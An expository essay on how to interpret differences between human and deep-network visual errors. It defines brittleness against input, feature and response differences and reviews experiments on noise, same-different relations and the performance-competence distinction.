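# Brittleness or different perception: how to interpret the errors of people and deep networks

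## What brittleness means, and other reasons for a difference in errors

In machine learning, brittleness is a system's tendency to fail badly after a change to its input that should have made little difference. Deep neural networks are most often called brittle, because some of their mistakes look absurd to people. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes networks that labelled an overturned school bus on a wintry road as a snowplow, and a honeycomb-patterned umbrella as a chain-link fence. People make plenty of mistakes too, but rarely these ones, and many researchers have taken this difference as a sign that networks process images in a fundamentally different way from people.

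A person and a network may make different errors on the same photograph for reasons other than brittleness. They may receive different signals from it, or receive much the same signal but rely on different parts of it. The network may also have to choose from a fixed list of labels while the person can say anything. Any of these can occur alongside brittleness.

A deep neural network is a series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sums and passes the results on. In image classification, the task behind most of this research, the input is a grid of pixel values and the output is a score for each label on a list. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. A training program runs the network on labelled examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce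 its errors. The training distribution is the range of those examples and how often each kind appears.

Developers usually hold back some of the examples from training and test the finished network on them. The result predicts later performance only if later inputs resemble the earlier ones. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a network for grading diabetic eye disease that had matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because staff had taken them in poor light. Whether the network was brittle depends on what those photographs still showed.

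### Robustness, and the information that remains

Researchers more often define the opposite property, robustness. In *Robust Classification in ML*, Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) give the common definition, that a classifier is robust if its answers stay the same under small changes to the input. Freiesleben and Grote's more general definition requires specifying four things: what should stay stable (the target, such as accuracy), what varies (the modifier, such as lighting), the range of variation that counts (the domain) and how much movement in the target is acceptable (the tolerance). The target is robust if no change in the modifier within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. On this account, it makes little sense to call a network robust without saying what it is robust to, because the same network could stay accurate in dim light and fail under a slight blur.

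Stability cannot be the only aim, however. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves a result that shows why. Suppose a network sorts images of handwritten digits, and any realistic image can be turned into any other through a series of tiny steps, with a realistic image at each step. Suppose also that whenever the network answers "2", it must answer "2" for every image within some fixed small distance. If it answers "2" for a clear 2, it must give the same answer after one step, then after the next, and so on until the image is a clear 3 and the network must still call it a 2. A behaviour can therefore meet the requirement everywhere only if the network shows it on every input or on none. Hornischer considers looser definitions of stability that avoid this result, including a probabilistic one. But some changes should alter the answer, because they remove or replace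 the evidence for it.

A system is brittle when its performance drops a lot under a change that leaves it enough information to do the task. Neither a doctor nor a network can grade a photograph of a retina taken in complete darkness, so failing to grade it isn't evidence that either is brittle. But if the picture is only dim and a specialist can still grade it, the network's failure starts to look like brittleness.

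The condition applies to people as well. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found that people recognised objects in distorted images reliably better than chance in 54 of 65 conditions. In the most extreme conditions people performed at chance level, and the researchers suggest that little or no recognisable information was left. That is probably right, but chance performance shows only that people could not use whatever information remained.

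Vision scientists can measure what remains more directly, at least for simple tasks. They calculate the score of an ideal observer, a hypothetical decision-maker that makes the best possible use of the signal. Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, reviews a classic case, the detection of a spot of light against a bright background. Photons arrive at random, so a background that delivers N photons on average fluctuates by about √N. The spot has to exceed that fluctuation to stand out, so even an ideal observer's detection threshold grows in proportion to √N. People follow the same law over a limited range of brightness. Within that range, their loss of sensitivity isn't evidence of a defect in the eye or brain, because the light itself carries less information about the spot. Geisler concludes that if human performance falls and the ideal score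 does not, the visual system is failing to use some of the information in the stimulus.

This method is hard to apply to photographs because an ideal observer has to know which stimuli are possible and how often each occurs. Experimenters control those frequencies in the laboratory, but Geisler thinks that measuring the information in most real-world tasks may be impossible. Researchers usually have to rely on indirect evidence. If some observer can do the task from the altered image alone, the image contained enough information for the task.

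There is a further question about the word "enough". Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. In the classical theory of information, which ignores the cost of computation, the message may reveal the enemy's plans completely. To someone who cannot break the code it reveals almost nothing. They therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction rules that an observer is able to use:

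I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the input and Y is the correct answer. H_V(Y) measures the uncertainty about the answer that remains when the best rule in V predicts it without the input, and H_V(Y | X) measures the uncertainty that remains when the best rule in V can use the input. The difference is the usable information. If V contains every possible rule, the formula gives the classical quantity.

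Whether a network counts as brittle depends heavily on the choice of V. If V includes every conceivable rule, a network counts as brittle for failing to read encrypted photographs, which is unreasonable. If V contains only the trained network itself, any information it fails to use counts as unavailable, so no network could be brittle. A reasonable middle course is to let V contain the rules that the same kind of network could learn with different training.

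### An observer in two stages

A useful model of any observer, human or artificial, has two stages. An early stage e turns the stimulus s into a signal, z = e(s), and a learned stage d turns that signal into an answer, a = d(z), under the test's rules.

For a person, the early stage is roughly the eye. Zhang, Cottaris and colleagues (2022) model it in detail in *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding*. In their model, the lens blurs the image by an amount that depends on wavelength, three types of receptor cell sample the result at scattered points, and random noise enters the receptors' responses. For a network, the early stage is usually much simpler. Software reads the pixel values from a file, perhaps resizes the image, and rescales the numbers, and everything after that involves trained weights.

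| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input difference | The early stages give two observers different signals from the same stimulus. | The eye blurs fine detail that a pixel file keeps. |
| Feature difference | The signals are similar, but the two learned stages rely on different properties of them. | Given a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, people answer by shape and many networks by texture. |
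| Response difference | The permitted answers, the instructions or the time allowed differ. | A network has to pick one label from a list, while a person can say "some odd stripes". |
| Brittleness | One observer's performance drops sharply although its signal still holds enough information. | A network fails on dim photographs that a similar network, after other training, classifies well. |

Brittleness is a property of a single observer under a particular kind of change, whereas the three differences are relations between two observers, so a disagreement between a person and a network cannot establish that either is brittle. Both observers have full information about the shape and texture of the elephant-skinned cat, but they weigh the two differently. Poor performance on a test also need not mean that the underlying ability is missing. In Firestone's example of a response difference, two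 people look at Michelangelo's *David* and one says "man" while the other says "marble", though each might well have given the other's word as a second choice.

Two observers can also make different errors on the same signal because one has knowledge that the signal doesn't contain. In *Optimality of Human Contour Integration*, an ideal observer outperformed people at finding contours hidden in a display. Random noise in people's decisions explained only a small part of the gap. It mattered much more that the ideal observer had the exact settings used to generate each contour, while people did not know which kind of contour would come next.

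### Changes that never reach the observer

Geisler cites the general principle that once the neural responses to two stimuli become identical at some stage of vision, the organism cannot distinguish them. This happens constantly. Zhang and colleagues show that an image can vary in infinitely many ways without changing the modelled response of the receptors, apart from random noise.

A person who gives the same answer before and after a change has shown some tolerance of it only if they perceived the change. Freiesleben and Grote make this point in causal terms. If the modifier (the change) has no effect on the target (here, the person's answer), the target is trivially stable, which is not robustness in any interesting sense.

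A computer display can remove a change that a network receives. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose a pixel has the value 120 and a researcher's program adds 0.3 to it. A network that accepts fractions can receive 120.3, but an 8-bit display rounds the value back to 120 and shows the original image. Firestone notes that some adversarial perturbations, changes computed to alter a network's answer, are too small to appear on such a screen, so a person looking at the altered image there sees the original.

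This does not account for adversarial perturbations in general. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of its data, which for 8-bit images means below 1/255 of the full range. But the change in the paper's best-known demonstration was as large as the smallest 8-bit step, so it could survive in an ordinary image file. Whether a given change reaches a given observer has to be checked case by case.

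A network can also seem to resist an attack when the attack was in fact lost in rounding the image to whole pixel values. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, analysed 35 methods for computing adversarial images and concluded that this rounding affects 29 of them. In their experiments, it could cut a method's success rate from 100 percent to 10 percent.

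### A worked example

In an invented example, a person names the object correctly in 90 percent of clear photographs and in 80 percent after an experimenter adds random noise to the pixels. A network scores 95 percent on the clear photographs and 40 percent on the noisy ones. The experimenter then trains a second network of the same design on both clear and noisy photographs. The second network scores 92 percent on noisy photographs it was not trained on.

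The second network's score shows that the pixels contained the necessary information. Both networks have the same early stage, so they received the same input, and both choose from the same list of answers. Differences in input or permitted answers therefore cannot explain why the first network got most of the answers wrong. By the definition above, the first network is brittle under this kind of noise.

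The second network's score of 92 percent shows that the information was still there despite the noise. If it had also scored 40 percent, that would not have shown that the noise had destroyed the information, because the training might have gone badly or the design might have been wrong for the job. An ideal observer might score even higher than 92 percent.

The first network's training in the example may not have been comparable to the person's experience. The person has spent decades looking at things through rain, at dusk, through dirty windows and on bad television sets, while the first network may never have processed a noisy image before the test. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, list this difference among the obstacles to a fair comparison, since the brain benefits from lifelong experience while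 a network usually learns from the stimuli of one task. Xu, Dickens and colleagues add that people have no finite, controlled training distribution. It is therefore unclear what would make an image as unfamiliar to a person as the noisy photographs were to the first network.

The person lost 10 points and the first network lost 55. Only the person was practised, so these figures support the claim that this network, after this training, is brittle under this noise, but they don't measure how much more fragile networks are than people. The person's 10-point loss could come from the eye, the learned stage or a moment's inattention.

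### What "perceived" can mean

A weak point of the two-stage description is the border between the stages. In people, the border has some basis in anatomy, since the lens and the receptors work in much the same way whatever the person has learned. But the researcher still decides where to draw it. Geisler's method lets the researcher move the ideal observer along the visual pathway and measure how much information each stage loses. In *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses*, the unit of analysis can be a whole organism or a single stage of processing.

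It is harder to decide where the input ends and the learned stage begins in a network, because developers typically train networks end to end, adjusting the weights in every layer to reduce errors in the final answer. No layer is assigned specifically to perceiving or deciding. Suppose that noise scrambles the fifth layer's output so thoroughly that no later layer could recover the object. If we count the pixels as the input, the network received the information it needed and failed to use it, which is brittleness. If we instead count the fifth layer's output as the input, the same failure looks like an input difference, because the learned stage received a useless signal.

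Information theory does not supply a natural border either. In the classical sense, processing can never add information about the correct answer beyond what the pixels contain. But Xu, Zhao and colleagues point out that computation can increase usable information, just as decoding a message makes it easier to act on. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) covers the reverse situation, in which a layer holds a great deal of information about the answer in a form so tangled that a simple next step can extract little of it. A middle layer might thus contain less information than the pixels in the classical sense but more usable information.

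Arguments about whether networks "perceive" images differently from people are hard to settle because "what is perceived" can mean either the signal an observer receives or the features the observer uses to reach an answer. An adversarial pattern that people can't see may be missing from the signal their eyes send to the brain, or it may be in that signal but not affect their judgement. The least confusing convention is to treat the pixels, before any trained weights are applied, as what a network receives, and to say "receive" or "use" instead of "perceive".

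### Different features and brittleness together

Even when a network perceives things differently from people because it uses different features, its failures can still be due to brittleness, and an experiment by Funke and colleagues shows why.

Funke and colleagues drew images in which a chain of straight black lines on a grey background either formed a closed shape or stayed open, with shorter open lines scattered around it as distractors. When people chose between two images, they identified the closed shape 88 percent of the time. A standard image network, trained further on these drawings, classified 99.95 percent of new examples correctly. The researchers then tested the network on 15 variations without further training. It did well on several, including drawings with no distractors and drawings whose main outline had more edges. When the lines changed in thickness or colour, its accuracy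 fell almost to chance.

A line's thickness and colour don't affect whether it closes up. As long as the lines remain visible, the altered drawings contain all the information the task requires, so the collapse meets the definition of brittleness. People scored about 91 percent when the lines were white instead of black. Funke and colleagues expected people to do well on the other variations too, but white lines were the only variation they reported human scores for.

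The collapse is also evidence that people and the network use different features. Researchers believe that people detect closed shapes at least partly by following the line around. To test whether the task could be solved without doing this, Funke and colleagues trained a second network that could use only evidence from small patches, 33 pixels wide in an image 256 pixels wide. It still reached nearly 90 percent accuracy. It relied partly on the loose end of a short line, which appeared in these drawings only when the main shape was open. The first network apparently depended on something else, because it succeeded on a variation that obscured this clue, while the second network failed. What the first network used is unknown, and Funke and colleagues caution that its failures do not prove that it had learned nothing about closedness.

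If the first network relied on a pattern that accompanies closed shapes only when the lines are black and of a certain thickness, that would explain the whole result. The pattern would have worked very well on the original drawings and disappeared when the lines changed, even though the shapes were still closed. The difference in features would then cause the brittleness. Hornischer gives a more familiar example, in which a network learns that grass predicts cows and then fails on a cow standing somewhere else.

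## Performance and competence: when a failure does not show a missing ability

A system that fails a test may lack the ability being tested, or it may have the ability but be unable to show it under the test conditions. Cognitive scientists call what a system knows or can do its competence, and what it does on a given occasion its performance. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". A listener who gets lost in a sentence full of nested clauses still knows how clauses fit together but has run out of working memory. By contrast, a person who speaks only English cannot understand Mandarin because they don't know the language.

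Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with networks have neglected the distinction between performance and competence, and that they should borrow the methods psychologists use to study infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they do not know that things fall. Psychologists therefore looked for a measure that needs no dexterity. They staged puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants looked longer at the floating object, apparently because it violated an expectation, which suggests that they already knew something about gravity.

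Fairer conditions can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this may be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who was raised by human parents alongside human children. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary was far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the grammar. Because Nim failed even though he didn't have to speak, Firestone thinks we can be more confident that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

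### Three rules for a fair comparison

Firestone draws three rules from recent experiments, one of which is to give machines the same limits as humans, for instance by passing images through a model of the eye before they reach a network. The rule also applies outside vision. Programs that beat the best players at fast video games often use strategies that experts find nonsensical, but they may also have a constant view of the whole map and faster reactions than any person. Without those advantages, they might play more like people.

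Another rule is to place machine-like limits on humans, by making people choose from a network's list of labels or by showing them an image only briefly. The last rule is to fit the task to each participant, because identical conditions are sometimes unfair. Psychologists who study reward give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults, since money would not motivate a rodent. Researchers have applied this idea to vision by selecting small image fragments separately for people and for networks.

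A single study need not follow all three rules. Firestone asks anyone who infers a deep difference from a failure to either test the relevant constraints or argue that they don't matter, as developmental psychologists already must.

The rules support an inference in two directions. If a difference vanishes once a constraint is the same on both sides, the constraint probably caused it and the difference was superficial. If the difference survives, it is more likely to be deep. How much more likely depends on how many of the plausible constraints the experimenters dealt with. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the difference is deep, and let m be the probability that the experimenters would miss the constraint responsible for a superficial one. If a deep difference always survives, then

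P(deep | survives) = p / (p + (1 − p)m)

If p and m are both 50 percent, survival raises the probability of a deep difference only to 67 percent. If m is 10 percent and p is still 50 percent, the probability rises to 91 percent. These values of p and m are invented, and nobody knows the real value of m because nobody has a complete list of constraints.

A difference in performance can also vanish because the new conditions prevent anyone from showing the ability. For example, a literate and an illiterate person read equally badly in the dark. A fair test therefore has to remain able to detect a difference in ability.

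Tests of people can be insensitive even in good conditions. Firestone suggests extending the rules to hearing and cites *Can you hear me now?* (2020), in which Michael Lepori and Firestone argue that ordinary questions miss part of what people perceive. A listener who cannot write down the words in a distorted recording might still be able to tell it from noise that contains no speech, or pick the right words out of two options. A researcher who asked only for a transcription would conclude that the listener had understood nothing. Developers can usually see a classifier's score for every possible answer, so comparing people and machines in this way can make them look more different than they are.

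### Judging whether two shapes are the same

Firestone's own example of a difference that remains under fair testing comes from *Not-So-CLEVR* (2018) by Kim, Ricci and Serre. They trained nine convolutional networks on puzzles about simple outlined shapes. Such networks apply the same small filters across the whole image and combine the results over larger and larger areas. The nine networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when they had to tell whether two shapes were the same. People need six examples to learn one such puzzle, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

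None of the three rules seems to explain away the networks' failure. People did better than the networks, so giving the networks human limitations should not help, and Kim, Ricci and Serre ruled out sharpness of vision as an explanation. People and networks chose between the same two answers. The images were plain and not obviously designed to suit people, and ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. Firestone compares these networks to Nim. The conclusion is limited to these architectures (network designs), and it leaves open the possibility that another test might reveal the ability.

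Other researchers soon reported networks that could do the task, but only on images much like those in their training. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder test by Puebla and Bowers (2022), who made several sets of images with different kinds of shape, including irregular outlines, arrows and straight lines. Networks trained on one set failed on most of the others, and some failed on a new set even after training on all the rest. The large convolutional networks in that study had already learned from more than a million photographs.

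Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, got a different result by varying the architecture and the earlier training. They compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from its first layer. Some networks started with random weights. Others had already been trained to label photographs or, through a method called CLIP, to match 400 million images with their captions. The researchers then trained each network on 6,400 images of two objects and tested it on new objects.

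Networks that started with random weights stayed at chance on the outlined shapes, which agrees with the 2018 result. The CLIP-trained transformer did far better. The table gives its median accuracy over five runs, where chance is 50%.

| Final training on | Tested on outlines | Tested on handwritten characters | Tested on coloured, textured shapes | Tested on photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
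| Outlines | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs of objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

After training on outlines, the network could apply the relation to every other kind of object, although one run in five did much worse. The CLIP-trained transformers also scored 80 to 90 percent on realistic scenes of three-dimensional objects on a table, without any training on such scenes. Two copies of an object never matched pixel for pixel in these scenes, so the transformers were not just matching pixels.

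In the bottom row, the network trained on photographs was perfect on new photographs but no better than guessing on outlines. Its perfect score on photographs was therefore poor evidence that it had learned a general idea of sameness. The same kind of network could handle outlines after different training, which shows that the outlines contained enough information. The failure was thus brittleness in the sense defined earlier.

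Colour and texture explain part of this pattern. Tartaglini and colleagues trained a network on coloured shapes, then showed it pairs that matched in colour and texture but differed in shape. It answered "same" for 89 percent of them. After training on plain grey shapes, the figure was 2 percent. It isn't clear that the network's "same" answers after the coloured training should count as failures. In the original training images, objects that differed did so in shape, texture and colour at once, so the network couldn't learn which of these mattered. A person given only those examples and no instructions might also have been unsure what "same" meant.

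### Changing only the method of training

The transformer's success leaves open whether convolutional networks are unsuited to the same-different relation. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) revisited the architectures that Kim, Ricci and Serre had used. They trained networks with two, four and six convolutional layers on ten versions of the task, each with a different kind of shape. With ordinary training, the networks performed almost exactly at chance on most versions, even on new images of the kinds of shape they had trained on.

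Gupta and colleagues then kept the architectures and the training images and changed only the training algorithm. Ordinary training looks for a single set of weights φ that makes the total error across all tasks as small as possible:

Σ_t L_t(φ)

Here L_t is the error on task t. The alternative, a form of meta-learning, looks for starting weights θ that become good at each task after a small adjustment:

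Σ_t L_t(θ − α∇L_t(θ))

The term ∇L_t(θ) gives the direction in which the error on task t rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. The network received four to ten labelled examples with one kind of shape, adjusted its weights, and then had to classify three more images of that kind. The algorithm changed the starting weights so that the network would do better after such adjustments. Starting weights tied to the details of one kind of shape would be little use for the others, so the method favours weights that reflect what the tasks have in common.

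The six-layer network became almost perfect on all ten versions, while the two-layer network remained at chance on most. The researchers then trained the six-layer network on all but one kind of shape and tested it on the kind left out, repeating this for every kind. Accuracy was about 95 percent or higher for all but three kinds. The network did worst on the set made of lines, but still consistently better than chance. Much larger convolutional networks had scored at chance on the lines in Puebla and Bowers's study.

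Both methods used the same images, so missing examples cannot explain why ordinary training failed. But meta-learning also let the network practise on a few labelled examples before it answered, which ordinary training does not. The result shows that these networks can adapt very quickly to a new kind of shape, but it is weaker evidence that they can recognise sameness without any practice.

### What the later results do to the inference

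Firestone was right that the difference between people and networks did not come from the eye, the answer options or the choice of images. A network that stays at chance on millions of examples has not learned the task, and an awkward test does not explain its failure. But Kim, Ricci and Serre also drew a broader conclusion about what feedforward networks (which pass signals in one direction only) can learn efficiently and robustly. That conclusion looks too strong now that the same designs have succeeded with another training method.

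The three checks did not cover the constraint of training, and the comparison with Nim hides this gap in the argument. Nim's teachers changed the chimpanzee's upbringing as well as the form of its answers. The convolutional networks of 2018 had no comparable upbringing, since they started with random weights and learned only from the puzzles. Firestone does treat training as a constraint elsewhere, when discussing networks that rely on texture because nothing in their training required them to use shape.

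What success after retraining shows also depends on what "competence" means. If it means what a system knows now, retraining gives a network a new competence, just as a Mandarin course does for an English speaker. If it means what a system can learn, success after retraining shows that the network already had the competence. Gupta and colleagues' result supports only a claim about competence in the second sense. Tartaglini and colleagues have some evidence for competence in the first, stricter sense. They left the CLIP-trained transformer unchanged and trained only a simple linear classifier to read its output. The classifier reached 80 to 100 percent accuracy, depending on the kind of object, so the transformer's output already contained accessible information about sameness before the network had any training on the task.

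A large difference in the amount of experience remains. Gupta and colleagues' training set has roughly 100,000 images, and CLIP's had 400 million. Tartaglini and colleagues note that infants less than a year old need fewer than ten examples to generalise the relation, though those infants already had months of visual experience before the experiment. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that human learning in general involves more training examples than people usually assume. Buckner also warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of what people can do. Even so, nobody has closed the gap in experience on this task, and that gap is a better candidate for a deep difference between people and networks than the ability to generalise the relation.

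### The charge that the distinction is untestable

A determined defender can find an excuse for any failure. If equal answer options don't remove the difference, the defender can blame the input, the instructions, the training method, the amount of data or the number of layers. Nobody observes competence directly, so the defender never has to stop. Research on sameness could serve as an example. Networks failed in 2018 and transferred the relation poorly in 2022, and they succeeded in 2023 only with a new architecture and hundreds of millions of captioned images. If no result could count against the claim that networks have an ability, the claim is empty. Firestone even leaves open the possibility that Nim might learn language under some still more accommodating test.

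The best reply is that particular excuses can be tested even if the general distinction between performance and competence cannot. The claim that babies drop toys because of poor motor control predicted that they would show some knowledge of gravity when they did not have to use their hands. If they had looked equally long at both puppet shows, that excuse would have failed. The idea that blurry vision explains the same-different result did fail. An excuse is reasonable if it names a constraint, if there is independent evidence for it, and if the excuse's defenders agree in advance on what should happen when the constraint is removed.

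Bowers and colleagues similarly call for "severe" tests, which are very likely to refute a claim if it is false. Gupta and colleagues' experiment is good by that standard because it changed the training algorithm and held the images and architecture fixed. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that CLIP training's advantage over ordinary training may come from differences in the number of images, their variety or the presence of captions, some of which may contain words like "same" and "different". We cannot determine from their experiment which explanation is right.

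The charge does hold against very general claims, because no list of failures can refute the statement that some network, with some training, could do a task. Bowers and colleagues report that one group of their critics accepts this about its own research programme, describing neural network modelling as a language for stating theories and saying that the language itself cannot be false. They also complain that reviewers and editors have told them that showing a network fails isn't enough, and that they should find a way to make it more like people. If that is common, journals will contain more repaired failures than unrepaired ones, and the differences between networks and people will look more superficial than they are.

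### Findings that networks do not reproduce

Bowers and colleagues also argue more broadly that deep networks account for almost no findings from the psychology of vision. Networks predict people's responses, or their brain activity, well across large and varied collections of images. But shape, colour and texture tend to go together in such collections, so a network can predict human responses well while using different features from those people use. Bowers and colleagues put more weight on controlled experiments, which change one property at a time.

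In one such experiment, people learned to identify figures made of connected lines. The experimenters then altered the figures, either by moving one line from above its neighbour to below it, or by moving two lines, which changed more of the image but kept all such relations intact. People often mistook the figures with intact relations for the originals, but rarely made that mistake when a relation had changed. Networks confused both kinds with the originals, even after explicit training on the relations. This makes it harder to attribute the difference between people and networks to a lack of suitable training, though the same-different results show that the training method can matter too.

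In another example, people see two short vertical lines, one above the other and slightly out of line, and judge which way the top one is shifted. This is harder when a square surrounds the lines, but becomes much easier again when the display also includes a row of other squares. Standard networks do not show this recovery.

In a commentary published with the article, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos answer that any list of failures describes networks only at one point in time, and that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's success stories". They find it unsurprising that networks trained to label still photographs fail at other kinds of tasks, and note that for many of these tasks no other model that works from images succeeds either. In another commentary, Summerfield and Thompson suggest that standard networks resemble only the visual pathway that identifies objects, which is one of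 two main visual pathways in the brain. Damage to the other pathway, which represents where things are, can leave patients struggling to compare or count objects. If they are right, a network may need an additional component for such tasks, not just a fairer test.

Bowers and colleagues respond that they never proposed abandoning networks, and that modifying them is one of several approaches they recommend. They object to treating expected improvements as evidence about current models. They also point to older models that cannot recognise photographs but do explain some of the findings, including part of the effect with the squares. The later experiments favour Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos on sameness, which was on the list of failures. Bowers and colleagues had written in their response that networks succeeded at it only when the test images resembled the training images, and the experiments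 showed otherwise. This one reversal is weak evidence about the other failures on the list.

Much of the list also concerns resemblance to human vision more than brittleness. A network that judged the two lines equally well with or without the squares would be a poor model of a person but more robust than one. Networks' ability to memorise the labels of about a million images of random dots, which no person could do, is likewise a difference from people rather than a sign of brittleness.

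Bowers and colleagues describe an attempt to remove that last difference by giving networks human-like limits. The researchers added noise to the networks' internal signals, narrowed the channel after the input, as the optic nerve does, and capped how strongly each unit could respond. The modified networks became much better at learning real photographs than random dots, as people are, but they were no better than before at recognising degraded photographs. By Firestone's inference, the networks' ability to memorise random dots looks like a superficial difference from people, while their difficulty with degraded images is more likely to be a deep one, at least for networks with that training.

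## Accuracy of people and networks as images are degraded

Researchers compare people and networks by showing both the same photographs, degraded by a distortion such as noise or blur at several strengths. Both name the object in each picture, and the researchers plot accuracy against distortion strength. An observer is robust if its accuracy stays high until little of the object remains, and brittle if its accuracy falls early.

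People and networks usually choose from the same list of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing is correct 6.25 percent of the time. Sharing a list removes a difference in how specific their answers are. Many networks learn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and choose among 1,000 labels that include over a hundred breeds of dog, while a person looking at a German shepherd will usually say "dog". Experimenters therefore add up a network's scores for all the labels within each category and take the category with the highest total as its answer.

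### Early results with blur and noise

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, used a harder list of ten dog breeds. They recruited 15 people online, who studied 25 labelled photographs of each breed before the test. They later dropped one participant who had scored 8 percent on clean photographs. People averaged 92.9 percent on clean photographs, and three networks did about as well. Under noise and blur, people did much better than the networks, including networks the researchers had trained further on distorted photographs. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks lost it faster under noise.

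The procedure may have exaggerated the gap between people and networks. Each photograph appeared first at its strongest distortion, and an observer who named the breed correctly got credit for all the weaker levels. With ten breeds and five levels, a person who guesses at random at each level has a 41 percent chance of at least one correct guess (1 − 0.9⁵). A network that repeats a wrong answer gains nothing from the extra attempts. The networks also received little further training, with only 25 photographs per breed.

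The gap was smaller in a second experiment, in Dodge and Karam's *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017). Eight people in a laboratory saw pictures of easily distinguished animals, such as elephants and flamingos, for a tenth of a second, too short for an eye movement. People were far more accurate than networks trained only on clean photographs. Networks trained on distorted photographs came close to human accuracy except at the strongest levels of distortion. Dodge and Karam note that colour alone may be enough to tell such animals apart, so a harder task might have shown a larger gap.

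### Twelve distortions and three networks

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reported a much larger comparison, with twelve distortions and 82,880 trials. Five or six people took part in most of the experiments. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern called a mask for another 200, and the person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers used the mask to cut short further processing of the picture, because the brain can send signals from later stages back to earlier ones, while their three networks (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) only pass signals forward.

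Two of the distortions changed only the colours, by turning the picture grey or swapping each colour for its opposite. Others lowered the contrast, rotated the picture, blurred it, removed everything except fine detail, or added a random amount to every pixel (uniform noise). Two more altered the wave patterns that make up an image, by shifting them (phase noise) or giving every picture the same average mix of coarse and fine patterns (power equalisation). The last three were versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which jumbles a picture's structure and is meant to resemble how objects look at the edge of vision.

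People and networks were about equally accurate on the two colour changes. People were slightly more accurate on low contrast, phase noise and power equalisation, and more accurate by a larger margin on all the others. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), used some different networks and gives exact figures for mild uniform noise, which changed each pixel by at most a tenth of the range from black to white.

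| Observer | Accuracy without noise (%) | Accuracy with mild noise (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5 | 75.1 | 5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 | 50.7 |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people before noise was added to the images, so a general weakness at the task does not explain its failure on the noisy ones. People were still 75 percent accurate on the noisy images, which shows that those images contained most of the information an observer needs.

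Part of the human advantage may have come from the eye. Each picture was 256 pixels wide and covered only three degrees of the visual field. At about 85 pixels per degree, the blur of the eye's lens probably smoothed out some of the noise before it reached the receptors. This difference in input would have helped people, but it would not excuse the networks' errors, because a network can learn to average neighbouring pixels. Lens blur also seems a poor explanation for the eidolon results, where people scored 75.3 percent and the networks averaged 38.3 percent at one middling strength of distortion.

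Low contrast was an exception to the general pattern. People had no advantage over VGG-16 in the low-contrast range as a whole, and at 1 percent of the original contrast, people were at chance while VGG-16 scored 17.5 percent.

### Why the networks kept answering "bottle"

As the distortions grew stronger, the networks gave the same few answers to almost everything. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the answers,

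H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of answers that go to category i. An observer who uses all 16 categories equally often scores 4 bits, and one who always gives the same answer scores 0. People kept spreading their answers fairly evenly. Under fairly strong noise, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92 percent of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 86 percent, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5 percent. With still more noise, the entropy for AlexNet and GoogLeNet fell almost to zero.

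The networks' most frequent answers differed between networks and between distortions, and did not match the category frequencies in ImageNet. The networks were therefore not falling back on the most common category in their training, which would be a reasonable response to having no usable signal. Adding up the scores within each category favours "dog", because so many labels are dog breeds, but that cannot explain the frequent "bottle" answers.

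Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks may treat the noise as part of the object's texture, whereas people perceive it as a layer in front of the object. If so, noise both hides evidence for the right answer and supplies evidence for a wrong one. The networks would then be brittle because they use a different feature from people. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

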